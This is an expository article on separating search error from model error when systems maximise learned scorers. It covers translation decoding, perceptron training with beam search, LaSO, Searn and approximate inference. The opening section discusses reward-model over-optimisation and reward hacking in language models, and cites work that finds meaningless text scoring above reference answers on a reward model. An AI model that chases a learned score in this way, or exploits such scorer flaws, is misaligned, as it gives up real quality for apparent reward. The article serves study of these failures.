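# Search error and model error when a learned reward model is maximised by search

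## Two ways a search for the highest score can fail

Many AI systems choose their output using a scorer and a search procedure. The scorer is a learned function that gives each candidate output a number meant to track its quality, and the search procedure looks for the candidate with the highest number. Speech recognisers score possible transcripts of an audio clip, translation programs score possible translations, and a chat assistant may draft several replies, score them and show the user only the one with the highest score.

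A system that searches for the highest-scoring output can return a bad output because the search misses the highest-scoring one or because the scorer rates a bad output above a good one. Structured prediction is the branch of machine learning that deals with outputs made of many interdependent parts, such as sentences and parse trees. Researchers in this field were counting the two faults separately by 2001. The distinction now also applies to language models, whose responses developers select with scorers trained on human preferences. Selecting more strongly for a high score often improves the responses at first and then makes them worse, a decline called over-optimisation.

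### Searching among texts that nobody can list

The argmax of a scorer is the output with the highest score. For text, no program can find it by scoring every candidate, because there are too many. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) calculate in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a translation system with a vocabulary of 32,000 words has 32,000^20 possible outputs of 20 words, about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

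Exact search, which always returns the highest-scoring text (the argmax), is feasible only when some property of the scorer lets a program rule out many texts without scoring each one. The log-probability that a translation model gives to a sentence has such a property because each added word can only lower it. The program can therefore drop any unfinished translation that already scores below a finished one. Stahlberg and Byrne used this to find the argmax for every sentence in a test set, and for more than half of the sentences it was the empty translation. Even a small change to the score, such as dividing it by the length of the text, removes this property, and a neural network that reads a whole response and returns a number has no similar property.

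So most systems search inexactly. Greedy search writes from left to right, adding the most likely next token (a word or a piece of one) at each step. It cannot undo a choice. *Neural Machine Translation*, a survey by Stahlberg (2019), illustrates the danger with a model whose most likely first token is "c", although everything that can follow "c" is improbable. Greedy search chooses "c" and must then continue with an improbable token.

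Beam search keeps the k best partial outputs, extends each with every possible next token, keeps the k highest-scoring results, and repeats until the leading candidate is complete. Greedy search is the case k = 1. In Stahlberg's example, beam search with k = 2 also keeps the second-best opening, "b", and finds the better sequence that begins "ba". But a wider beam can also end with a lower score than greedy search, because the path greedy search would have followed can drop out of the beam when other partial outputs score higher for a step or two. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search fails unless k grows exponentially with the length of the output.

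Best-of-n does no pruning. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a version that samples n complete responses from a language model, the base policy, and returns the one with the highest score. The method can return a response only if the base policy generates it. Suppose the base policy gives each of the 20 tokens in an ideal answer a probability of one half. It will then generate that answer about once in a million samples (2^20 is 1,048,576), so the samples in best-of-100 will almost never include it, however good the scorer is.

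### How a reward model gets its scores

The scorer in best-of-n is usually a reward model: a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Its training data are comparisons. A judge, human or machine, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard statistical model of such judgements, named after Bradley and Terry, in which the probability that one response wins depends only on the difference between the two scores. Write s for the score, y₊ for the response that the judge preferred and y₋ for the other. Training then minimises, over all pairs in the data,

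loss = −log σ( s(y₊) − s(y₋) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to about 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to about 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. The loss is also computed only on responses in the data, so the network's score for a text unlike any of them depends on how it happens to generalise.

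The loss applies to the score at the end of a response, but beam search has to rank unfinished responses. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models in the standard way from seven base models and used them to pick the better of two responses. Their picks matched the recorded preference in 84 to 94% of cases when they scored the full responses, and in 48 to 60% when they scored only the first half of each, where guessing gives 50%.

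One remedy is a process reward model, which is built to rate partial solutions step by step. *AgentRM* (2025) describes a search guided by scores for partial work. It samples a batch of first steps, scores them, keeps the top few, samples several continuations of each, and repeats to the end. Another remedy is to use the reward model only at the end. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure that uses the language model's own probabilities, estimated from samples, to decide which partial responses to keep, and uses the reward model only to choose among the finished ones. This pruning can fail because a very rare token that appears once in N samples gets an estimated probability of 1/N, far above its real one, and enough such tokens can permanently push the right continuation out of the beam.

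Whichever search a system uses, it maximises a learned score as a stand-in for true reward, the quality that developers want and the scorer is meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "overoptimization" to describe optimising the learned score so hard that the true objective suffers. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Reward hacking", also a common phrase in this literature, refers to high estimated reward without real improvement.

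### Telling the two errors apart

A search error occurs when the search returns something other than the highest-scoring output. A model error occurs when the scorer rates a worse output at least as high as a better one. The first definition goes back at least to 2001, when *Fast Decoding and Optimal Decoding for Machine Translation* (Germann, Jahr and colleagues) applied it to programs that search for the most probable translation.

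The usual test for whether the search or the scorer caused a mistake needs only one output known to be better than the one the system returned. That output need not be the best possible. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a practical guide for engineers, gives the example of a speech recogniser that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The engineer computes the score of both sentences. If the correct transcript scores higher, the scorer ranked them correctly and the search failed to find the better one. If it scores the same or lower, the fault is in the scorer. Repeating the test over many mistakes shows which part to work on. If 95% of the mistakes come from the scorer, a perfect search would remove only about 5%. Ng applies the same test to a program that flies a helicopter, using a human pilot's landing as the comparison.

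When the test finds the scorer at fault, the search may also have failed by overlooking a third output with a still higher score. Identifying those cases requires the argmax itself, which Germann and colleagues found for short sentences by turning translation into an integer-programming problem. This took about 499 seconds for an eight-word sentence. They compared the result with the output of a fast decoder, which starts from a word-by-word gloss and repeatedly makes whichever small change raises the probability most, taking under 3 seconds per sentence. People judged a translation perfect if it conveyed the whole meaning in flawless English. The results for the 101 eight-word sentences were as follows.

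| Outcome for the fast decoder | Found the argmax? | Perfect translation? | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | yes | yes | 20 |
| Pure model error | yes | no | 38 |
| Deadly search error | no | only the argmax | 4 |
| Fortuitous search error | no | only the returned one | 5 |
| Harmless search error | no | both | 1 |
| Compound error | no | neither | 33 |

The decoder made 43 search errors. Four of them missed a perfect translation that exact search would have found, and five produced one that exact search would have missed. For 76 of the 101 sentences, the most probable translation was itself imperfect, so better search could have helped little. The numbers are small and the translation model is long obsolete, but the five fortuitous errors matter most here because they show that a failed search can give a better result than a successful one when the scorer is faulty.

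### What each error costs

A little algebra puts a size on that luck. Let r be the true reward, y* the truly best output, ŷ the scorer's argmax and ỹ the output that the search returned. The loss is the true reward the system gave up, r(y*) − r(ỹ). Adding and subtracting r(ŷ) splits it in two:

r(y*) − r(ỹ) = [r(y*) − r(ŷ)] + [r(ŷ) − r(ỹ)]

The first bracket is the loss from model error, which the system would suffer even if its search were exact. It cannot be negative, since no output has a higher true reward than y*. The second bracket is the loss from search error. It can be positive or negative, because ŷ has the highest score but may have a low true reward.

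Take three outputs:

| Output | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 9 |

Exact search returns C and loses 9. A search that covers only A and B returns B and loses 2. The loss from model error is still 9, and the loss from search error is 1 − 8 = −7, so the search error reduced the total loss by 7. Ng's test, with A as the known better output, correctly attributes the fault to the scorer because A scores below B. But the test doesn't show that the search also missed C, or that missing C left the user better off.

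Search error can help only when there is model error. If the scorer ranks every output correctly, then ŷ is y* (or ties with it), the first bracket is zero, and search error can only hurt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves the matching result that, in best-of-n with any base policy and any n, no reward model selects better than one that ranks all outputs correctly. Real reward models don't rank all outputs correctly, and their average accuracy is a poor guide to how much worse the selected output is as a result. Liu and colleagues make this point using the first bracket with its sign reversed. A reward model may be accurate on average over its training comparisons and still be badly wrong about the one output that maximisation selects.

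He et al. instead trace the loss to three sources: the accuracy of the reward model, the ability of the base model to produce the best response, and search failures. By a search failure they mean that the search eliminates y*, whereas a search error, as defined above, means that it misses ŷ. A search that drops C and keeps A therefore commits a search error but not a search failure. In the two-way split, a base policy that hardly ever generates ŷ is another cause of search error, because a sampling-based search cannot return a response it never draws.

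The split is hard to apply to a neural reward model because ŷ is usually unknown. Germann and colleagues, following earlier work by Wang and Waibel, remark that the only way to prove an output suboptimal is to produce one that scores higher. The difference between the two scores is a lower bound on how far the search fell short, and a better search can raise that bound considerably. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran two searches against a top-ranked reward model and found meaningless text that averaged 33.64 points in one and 43.78 in the other. Reference answers by GPT-5 averaged 17.48, and a third search could find text that scores higher than either of the first two did.

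Differences between searches are easier to measure. If two searches use the same scorer on the same prompt, the loss in true reward from model error is the same for both, so the gap in true reward between their outputs equals the difference in their losses from search error. An experimenter who can measure true reward can therefore find this difference by varying the search and holding the scorer fixed, without finding ŷ.

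The same cancellation gives an odd explanation of over-optimisation, in which the harm comes from losing a lucky search error. If we add a fourth output, D, to the table, with true reward 0 and score 0, and the base policy writes D 90% of the time, B 9%, C 1% and A practically never, then one sample has an average true reward of 0.73. Best-of-10 averages about 4.5, because it usually finds a B and seldom a C. The average peaks at about 5.9 when n is 26. Best-of-100 averages about 3.6, and best-of-1,000 almost always returns C and averages 1. The loss from model error stays at 9 throughout, so the rise and fall in true reward come entirely from changes in the loss from search error. That loss starts slightly positive, drops to about −4.9 at n = 26 and then climbs back towards zero as the search becomes closer to exact.

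Yet the search only got better at finding the highest score, and C was overrated from the start. True reward in the example declines after n = 26 because the made-up probabilities and scores make C both rare and top-scoring. An explanation would have to show why real scorers overrate outputs that their base policies rarely write, and use that to predict when true reward will start to fall and how far. The algebra doesn't show whether separating search error from model error helps with this or only locates the decline within the sum.

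## Why perceptron training can fail when the search is inexact

Training can cause a scorer to overrate bad outputs. Several algorithms for structured prediction run a search on every training example and adjust the scorer whenever the search returns a wrong output. If the search is inexact, some of those wrong outputs result from search errors, and adjusting the scorer in response can make it worse. The structured perceptron is the simplest of these algorithms, and its convergence proof shows which step can fail when the search is inexact.

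### The structured perceptron and its mistake bound

Collins (2002), in *Discriminative Training Methods for Hidden Markov Models*, introduced the algorithm for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, which labels every word in a sentence as a noun (N), a verb (V) and so on. The scorer is linear. A function Φ turns a sentence x and a candidate output y into a list of numbers, usually counts of features such as "a verb follows a noun". Each feature has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum w · Φ(x, y). Training starts with every weight at zero and passes repeatedly through the labelled sentences, doing the following for each one:

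1. Find the output z with the highest score under the current weights.
2. If z is the correct output y, leave the weights alone.
3. Otherwise, replace w with w + Φ(x, y) − Φ(x, z).

Suppose the highest-scoring tags for "the man saw the dog" wrongly make "saw" a noun. The update adds 1 to the weight for "saw" as a verb and subtracts 1 from the weight for "saw" as a noun. It also adds 1 to the weight for each run of three tags that appears only in the correct tagging, and subtracts 1 for each that appears only in the wrong one.

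Collins proved that the updates must stop if some setting of the weights gets every training example right. An update adds Δ = Φ(x, y) − Φ(x, z) to the weights. The data are separable with margin δ > 0 if there is a weight vector u of length 1 such that u · Δ ≥ δ for every training sentence and every wrong output z. Let R be an upper bound on the length of Δ.

The first half of the proof shows that the weights must grow. Each update changes u · w by

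u · (w + Δ) = u · w + u · Δ ≥ u · w + δ.

After k updates, u · w is therefore at least kδ, and so is the length of w, because u has length 1.

The second half shows that the weights can't grow that fast for long. Each update changes the squared length of w by

‖w + Δ‖² = ‖w‖² + 2 w · Δ + ‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖w‖² + R², **because w · Δ ≤ 0**.

The reason in bold is the only line of the proof that uses the search. The search returned the output with the highest score, so the correct output cannot score higher, and w · Δ is the correct output's score minus the returned one's. After k updates ‖w‖² is at most kR². Putting the halves together gives k²δ² ≤ kR², and so

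k ≤ R²/δ².

The number of candidate outputs doesn't appear in this bound, which is why the result is useful for sentences with exponentially many possible taggings.

Huang, Fayong and Guo (2012) observed in *Structured Perceptron with Inexact Search* that the line in bold requires only that z be a wrong output scoring at least as high as the correct one, even if z is not the argmax. They call such a case a violation. Exact search produces a violation every time it returns a wrong output. An inexact search may instead prune the correct output and return a wrong one that scores lower. Huang and colleagues call an update on such a pair invalid. By Ng's test, the scorer is at fault in a violation and the search is at fault in an invalid update.

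### A sentence on which training never settles

Huang and colleagues built a small example in which invalid updates keep the algorithm running forever. The only training sentence is "fruit flies fly .", with the correct tags N N V and a full stop. "Fruit" must be a noun, while "flies" and "fly" can each be a noun or a verb, which leaves four candidate tag sequences. The scorer has two features, which count how many times a noun follows a noun (N→N) and how many times the full stop follows a verb (V→.).

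| Tags | N→N | V→. | Score with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N N V . (correct) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| N N N . | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| N V N . | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N V V . | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The weights (1, 2) give the correct tags the highest score, so the data are separable. Scaling those weights to length 1 gives a margin of 1/√5, and the longest Δ has squared length 2, so with exact search the algorithm can make at most 2 ÷ (1/5) = 10 updates. If "N N N ." is the first wrong output and every later tie goes against the correct tags, the algorithm makes five updates with exact search and stops at (1, 2).

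In this example, greedy search chooses N whenever N and V tie. Training then runs as follows.

| Update | Weights before | Greedy output | Its score | Score of correct tags | Violation? | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | N N N . | 0 | 0 | yes | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | N V N . | 0 | 0 | yes | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | N N N . | 0 | 2 | **no** | (−1, 3) |
| 4 | (−1, 3) | N V N . | 0 | 2 | **no** | (0, 4) |

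The pattern repeats forever. The N→N weight alternates between 0 and −1, the V→. weight keeps growing, and every update from the third onwards is invalid. The correct tags score higher than N V V . only if the N→N weight is positive, and an update against N V V . would raise that weight. But greedy search never returns that sequence, because once it has chosen V for "flies", neither feature favours V over N for "fly", and the tie goes to N.

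The third update also makes the scorer worse. Before it, the correct tags and N V V . tie for the highest score, 2. After it, N V V . scores 3 and the correct tags still score 2. The algorithm changed the scorer because greedy search had missed the correct tags, even though they were tied for first. This search error during training therefore created a model error, which would remain even if exact search later replaced greedy search.

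### Updating at the point where the search goes wrong

Collins and Roark (2004) had proposed a practical remedy, "early update", eight years earlier in *Incremental Parsing with the Perceptron Algorithm*. They were training a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. With early update, the program stops the beam search as soon as the correct partial output drops out of the beam, updates the weights using only the partial outputs built so far, and moves on to the next sentence. They found that this greatly improved the parser, but left the formal justification to future work.

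Huang and colleagues showed how to ensure that every update is based on a violation, a case where the model scores an incorrect output at least as high as the correct one. A correct partial output drops out of the beam only when the ones that remain score at least as high, so an update that compares it with the best of them is always based on a violation. If the correct output survives to the end but doesn't come first, the ordinary update on the complete outputs is also based on a violation.

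Early update is slow because it learns nothing from the rest of the sentence after the first search error. Max-violation update, which Huang and colleagues proposed, lets the search run to the end. It then finds the length at which the best partial output in the beam outscores the correct one by the most, and updates on the partial outputs of that length. They also tried a hybrid, which makes the ordinary full-sentence update when that is valid and an early update when it isn't, and a "latest" update, which uses the longest partial outputs that still give a violation.

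*The Structured Weighted Violations Perceptron Algorithm* (Dror and Reichart, 2016) relaxed the requirement further. Its update takes a weighted average over several wrong outputs, each made by copying part of the predicted output into the correct one. Some of these may score below the correct output, as long as the average satisfies w · Δ ≤ 0.

Valid updates repair only the second half of the proof. The first half still requires separability, which must now cover partial outputs because the updates compare them. Data are beam-separable if some weights score every correct partial output above every wrong partial output of the same length, by a margin. This condition includes complete outputs, so beam-separable data are always separable in the ordinary sense.

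The reverse doesn't hold, as "fruit flies fly ." shows. After two words, N N must score higher than N V, which requires the N→N weight to be positive. After three words, N N V must score higher than N N N, which requires that weight to be negative. The evidence that "fly" is a verb comes from the V→. feature, which counts only once the search reaches the full stop. Early update with greedy search therefore also fails on this sentence. Every update is valid, but the weights alternate between (0, 0) and (−1, 0) forever. With this rule for ties, no weights make greedy search return the correct tags, so no choice of update can fix this.

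A slightly wider search can return the correct output. With the weights (1, 2) and a beam of two, N N V is in second place after the third word and moves into first at the full stop. Beam separability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a search to succeed. The weaker requirement, that some weights make the given search return every correct output, is called algorithmic separability.

### LaSO and Searn

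Daumé and Marcu (2005), in *Learning as Search Optimization*, developed LaSO, a method closely related to early update. When every correct partial output has dropped out of the beam, LaSO updates the weights, puts the correct partial output back as the only entry, and continues with the same sentence. It therefore trains on the whole sentence without letting the search continue from a mistake. Daumé and Marcu pointed out that separability under this scheme depends on both the data and the search, so data that are separable with exact search may not be separable with a beam. They also stated an error bound of the same form as Collins's.

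That convergence theorem was wrong. Xu and Fern (2007) reported a counterexample in *On Learning Linear Ranking Functions for Beam Search*, and Xu, Fern and Yoon (2009) analysed the problem at length in *Learning Linear Ranking Functions for Beam Search with Application to Planning*. The counterexample has one training case and a beam of two. The first step can go to B, which is correct, or to C or D. Good weights keep B and C, so the search never explores what follows D. When all the weights are zero, the three options tie and the tie-breaking rule keeps B and D. Two continuations of D then push E, the correct second step, out of the beam. Both have the same features as E, so the update, which is E's features minus the average of theirs, is zero and the weights never change.

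Daumé and Marcu had measured the margin only over the comparisons that arise when good weights guide the search, but during training poor weights lead it to other comparisons. Xu and colleagues restored the bound for a modified LaSO by requiring the correct partial output to score higher than every wrong one at the same depth. For tasks with a single correct path, this condition is equivalent to beam separability. They could not prove convergence for the original LaSO even under a stricter condition.

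They also proved a result that allows for some wrong partial outputs outscoring the correct one. Suppose that, at each depth, weights of length 1 put the correct partial output ahead of all but b′ rivals by at least δ₁, and that those b′ rivals lead it by at most δ₂. Training then converges for any beam width b greater than b* = (1 + δ₂/δ₁)b′, after at most

(R/δ₁)² (1 − b*/b)⁻²

updates. The bound falls as the beam widens, which fits the intuition that a scorer has less to learn when the search does more of the work. "Fruit flies fly ." meets the condition with b′ = 1 and δ₁ = δ₂, since N N N is the only rival that ever leads. That gives b* = 2, so training with a beam of three is certain to find weights that keep the correct tags in the beam, though not necessarily in first place.

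*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) presents Searn, a method that does not use an argmax. Searn treats an output as a series of decisions and trains a classifier, called a policy, to make them one after another. The first policy reads the right decisions off the training labels. In each round, the program runs the current policy on the training sentences. At every point it tries each possible next decision, lets the policy finish the output, and records how much worse the result is than with the best decision. It trains a new classifier on these costs, mixes it into the policy at random, and repeats until the policy no longer depends on the labels. The classifier thus learns from the situations that its own earlier mistakes lead to. Daumé and colleagues prove that good performance on these individual decisions implies good performance on whole outputs. Searn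 does not try to maximise a score over whole outputs, so it cannot fail to find the maximum, and the line in bold in Collins's proof has no counterpart.

### How much invalid updates matter in practice

Huang and colleagues compared the update rules on dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The parser's features ruled out exact search, and the data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text annotated by hand for grammar. The results below are for a beam of 8, and the passes and hours are how long training took to reach the best accuracy on held-out data.

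| Update | Passes over the data | Hours | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.4 | 79.14 |
| Early | 38 | 15.4 | 92.09 |
| Hybrid | 11 | 5.6 | 91.95 |
| Latest | 9 | 4.5 | 91.96 |
| Max-violation | 12 | 5.5 | 92.18 |

Standard training did best after a single pass and did not improve with more. The most informative comparison is with the hybrid, which uses a different update only where the standard one would be invalid. This raised accuracy by almost 13 points. Huang and colleagues did not test a version that merely skips the invalid updates, so we don't know how much of the gain came from removing them and how much from adding useful ones in their place.

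The damage also depends on how often the search fails. In parsing, the proportion of standard updates that were invalid levelled off near 50% as the beam widened. In part-of-speech tagging, where the search is much easier, it quickly fell to zero. So with a beam of 7, standard training did almost as well in tagging as the other two methods, reaching 97.17% on held-out data, compared with 97.19% for early update and 97.20% for max-violation. With greedy search, where invalid updates were common, standard training reached 96.27%, compared with 96.97% for each of the other two.

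Exact search was feasible in tagging, so training with a narrow beam could be compared with training with exact search. Standard training with exact search took 162 minutes and scored 97.28% on test data. Max-violation training with a beam of only two took 26 minutes and scored 97.33%. The difference in accuracy is tiny, but the result supports the theory's claim that training depends on violations rather than on exact search.

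Machine translation, where the search is harder, gave a similar result. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Max-Violation Perceptron and Forced Decoding for Scalable MT Training*, found that more than half of standard updates were invalid in Chinese-to-English translation, even with a beam of 30. Translation quality fell as standard training continued. Max-violation training finished 2.0 points above the usual tuning method of the time on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Much of that margin came from the model's features, because it had over 7 million and the older method had 11. The comparison between standard and max-violation updates is therefore better evidence about invalid updates.

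The same experiment shows that making every update valid isn't enough. Yu and colleagues also tried a "local" update, which moves the weights towards whichever translation in the final beam is most similar to the human one. This update is always valid, yet it too did worse than the older method. A possible reason is that the first half of Collins's proof requires a single set of weights that scores the target of every update above its rival. Such weights may not exist when the target is whichever translation survived the search.

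### Neural sequence models

The bounds above assume a weighted sum of fixed features. A neural network learns its features as it trains, so the proofs no longer apply, but the training methods can still be used. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (Wiseman and Rush, 2016) adapted LaSO to recurrent networks, which read and write text one word at a time. Its loss is positive whenever the correct partial output fails to outscore the lowest-ranked entry in a beam of K by a margin of 1. At the last word, the correct output must outscore the best wrong output by the same margin. After each failure, the search restarts from the correct partial output.

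The method beat a standard network of the same design at putting shuffled words in order, parsing and translation. But early update did not work well in this setting, even when training started from an already trained network. Wiseman and Rush found this surprising because early update had worked well elsewhere, and they did not identify the cause. They cite other groups that had used early update with simpler feed-forward networks and max-violation update with a recurrent parser.

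Sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended text generation because its outputs are more varied, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Where beam search is still used, the mismatch between training and search reappears. *BEAR* (2026) addresses it in language models that recommend items by generating them token by token. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the right item probable as a whole, but beam search can still drop it if its first tokens are improbable. The direct solution is to train the model so that every prefix of the right item stays among the top B at its step, where B is the beam width. Early update and LaSO enforce this condition, but checking it requires running beam search on every training example, with up to B extra passes through the language model. *BEAR* therefore trains on an approximation that needs less computation because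 it avoids simulating the full search.

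## When approximate inference changes what can be learned

Beam search can fail during training because it prunes the correct output. Training can also fail with inexact methods that prune nothing, including some that guarantee a reported score close to the maximum. *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (Kulesza and Pereira, 2007) gives two small examples of such failures.

Both examples use graphs in which each node is a part of the output that needs a label, and each edge joins two parts whose labels affect each other's score. Inference means computing either the highest-scoring labelling or the probability of each label at each node. Exact inference is usually too slow on graphs with loops, so programs approximate it.

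Kulesza and Pereira point out that learning succeeds only if good weights exist and the training algorithm can find them. Whether good weights exist depends on the inference method, so they distinguish ordinary separability, which assumes exact search, from algorithmic separability, which requires weights that work with the method used. The first example is separable but not algorithmically separable, while training fails on the second even though it is both.

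### A triangle that no weights can label

Three nodes form a triangle. Node 1 can take label A or B, node 2 can take B or C, and node 3 can take C or A. Any two nodes share one possible label, so any pair can match, but only one pair can match at a time. For instance, if nodes 1 and 2 both take B, node 3 cannot match either.

An input is three numbers, one for each pair: (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) or (3, 3, 4). In the correct labelling, the pair with the largest number matches. The scorer multiplies each number by a positive weight for that pair, and a labelling's score is the product for the pair that matches. With weights (1, 1, 1), exact search labels all three inputs correctly, and it still does if the weights change slightly.

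A linear-programming relaxation replaces this search with an easier problem, in which the variable for each choice of label can take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1. A standard solver can find the optimum quickly, but the optimum may give a node half of one label and half of another. If all three nodes split evenly, each pair counts as half matched, and the input (4, 3, 3) scores (4 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5. The best labelling without splits scores 4, so the relaxation returns the even split, which does not show which pair should match.

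This happens despite an approximation guarantee. The half-and-half score is half the sum of three numbers, so it is at most 3/2 times the largest. The guarantee limits the error in the score, but an answer with nearly the right score can still have useless labels.

Changing the weights doesn't help. For the correct answer to (4, 3, 3) to score at least as high as half-and-half, the weights must satisfy

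4w₁₂ ≥ (4w₁₂ + 3w₂₃ + 3w₃₁)/2, or 2w₁₂ − 1.5w₂₃ − 1.5w₃₁ ≥ 0.

The other two inputs impose the same condition with the pairs exchanged. Adding the three conditions gives −(w₁₂ + w₂₃ + w₃₁) ≥ 0, which is impossible when the weights are positive. Kulesza and Pereira show that any weights that give the correct answers under exact search produce the half-and-half answer under the relaxation. Other weights can give the correct answer on one input but then give wrong answers on others. For example, the weights (3, 1, 1) make nodes 1 and 2 match on every input, which is correct only for (4, 3, 3).

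### Training that moves away from the weights that work

The other example uses loopy belief propagation, which repeatedly passes messages along the edges of the graph. The message from one node to a neighbour combines the node's own evidence about its label with the messages from its other neighbours. The result is exact if the graph has no loops, but otherwise evidence can travel round a loop and be counted more than once.

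The graph is a square with one diagonal. Each of its four nodes takes the label −1 or +1, and the edges reward agreement so strongly that all four must take the same label. Choosing +1 adds α to the score for each of the two nodes off the diagonal and β for each of the two nodes on it. Exact search therefore returns +1 when α + β is positive and −1 when it is negative. Belief propagation gives too much influence to the evidence from the nodes on the diagonal, which have an extra edge. Kulesza and Pereira calculate that it returns the sign of α + γβ, where γ is about 1.089.

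The two methods disagree only when α and β have opposite signs and almost cancel. The training data consist of two such inputs. With weights (w₁, w₂), input 1 has α = w₁, β = 0.95w₂ and correct label −1. Input 2 has α = w₂, β = 0.95w₁ and correct label +1.

| Weights | Input | Correct label | α + β | Exact search | α + 1.089β | Belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0.05 | +1, wrong | −0.035 | −1, right |
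| (1, −1) | 2 | +1 | −0.05 | −1, wrong | 0.035 | +1, right |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −0.05 | −1, right | 0.035 | +1, wrong |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | +1 | 0.05 | +1, right | −0.035 | −1, wrong |

So the data are separable, by (−1, 1), and algorithmically separable, by (1, −1). But suppose the perceptron starts from zero and predicts with belief propagation. It gets input 1 wrong and subtracts (1, 0.95) from the weights, then gets input 2 wrong and adds (0.95, 1), for a net change of (−0.05, 0.05). Every later pass repeats these two updates, so the weights reach (−1, 1) after 20 passes and keep moving away from (1, −1) forever.

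The perceptron finds weights that suit exact search. After a single pass, the weights (−0.05, 0.05) already give the correct labelling a higher score on both inputs, and the remaining mistakes are search errors. A rule that allowed only valid updates would stop training here and keep the weights from growing forever, but belief propagation would still get both inputs wrong. Kulesza and Pereira note that a slow search over a grid of possible weights would succeed, so the failure comes from combining this training algorithm with this inference method.

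### A relaxation as exact search over a larger set

The perceptron's guarantee still holds when inference uses a linear-programming relaxation. The valid labellings are corners of the region the solver searches. Allowing fractions adds new corners, such as the half-and-half answer, but removes none. Because a linear program always has an optimum at a corner, relaxed search is exact search over a larger set that includes some invalid outputs.

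Since the correct output is in this set, every mistake is a violation. Kulesza and Pereira conclude that Collins's mistake bound still holds if some weights score every correct output higher, by a margin, than every other corner, including the fractional ones. The triangle doesn't meet this condition. All the updates there are valid, but a pass that starts with weights (10, 10, 10) ends with (9, 9, 9).

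The paper also proves a bound for data that no choice of weights labels perfectly. It limits the expected loss on new inputs in terms of a cautious measure of training loss, which counts the loss of the worst output that the relaxation could plausibly confuse with the one it returned.

*Polyhedral Outer Approximations with Application to Natural Language Parsing* (Martins, Smith and Xing, 2009) distinguishes overgenerating inference, which searches a larger set that includes every valid output, from undergenerating inference, such as beam search, which searches only some of the valid outputs. With overgenerating inference, algorithmic separability implies ordinary separability, because an output that scores higher than everything else in the larger set also scores higher than every other valid output.

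The reverse holds if the margin is wide enough. Suppose the correct output scores higher than every other valid output by at least the number of parts in which they differ, and every fractional answer is within a distance L of at least two valid outputs. Martins and colleagues prove that relaxed inference then also returns every correct output, as long as the length of the weight vector is less than 1/(L√N), where N is the largest number of features that can be active in one part. This is because a fractional answer close to a wrong output cannot score much higher than that output, so a correct output that scores far above the wrong one also scores above the fractional answer.

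### Why a wrong model can predict better

If a program will always use approximate inference, its best weights may differ from the best weights for exact inference. Wainwright (2006), in *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model*, proved a result of this kind for models that predict probabilities. He considers data generated by a graphical model with true parameters. A program first estimates these parameters from samples. It then receives a noisy observation of a new sample and must predict the clean values, which requires the probability of each label at each node.

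In both steps, Wainwright uses the same approximation, a variant of belief propagation called tree-reweighted belief propagation, whose underlying optimisation problem has a single optimum. The estimation step picks the parameters with which this approximate method, given no new observation, reproduces the label frequencies in the data. This estimator is inconsistent, meaning it generally does not converge to the true parameters even with unlimited data.

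The benefit is clearest when the new observation is pure noise. In one of Wainwright's examples, a node's hidden value averages +1 if its label is 1 and −1 if its label is 0. The best prediction is then the probability of label 1 minus the probability of label 0. If label 1 has probability 0.7, the best prediction is 0.4. With the true parameters, the approximate method might compute that probability as 0.8 and predict 0.6. With Wainwright's parameters, it computes 0.7 by construction and predicts 0.4, so the error in the parameters exactly cancels the error in the inference.

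When the observation carries some information, the cancellation is only partial. Wainwright proves an upper bound on how much worse the predictions are than the best possible ones. The bound falls to zero when the observation is pure noise and when it is noise-free, since a noise-free observation needs no model. He also ran the comparison on a grid of 64 nodes, varying a signal parameter from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). Up to about 0.40, approximate inference predicted worse with the true parameters than with the "wrong" ones. Above that, the true parameters did slightly better.

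The proof requires stability, meaning that a small change in the parameters produces only a small change in the computed probabilities. Ordinary belief propagation can be highly unstable. When neighbouring nodes influenced each other strongly, its prediction error was as much as 50% above the optimum, and in some settings it did worse than a model that ignored the edges.

Ordinary belief propagation may also have no parameters that compensate for its errors. Heinemann and Globerson (2012), in *What Cannot be Learned with Bethe Approximations*, identify large classes of label frequencies that belief propagation cannot reproduce. One of their conditions for this failure depends on the graph only through its numbers of nodes and edges. For the square with a diagonal, this condition covers any data in which each node takes each label half the time and every linked pair agrees more than five-sixths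 of the time, so the failure extends well beyond one unlucky pair of inputs. Pitkow, Ahmadian and Miller (2011), in *Learning unbelievable marginal probabilities*, report that running belief propagation with several slightly different sets of parameters and averaging the results gets round the problem.

### Training for the inference that the system will use

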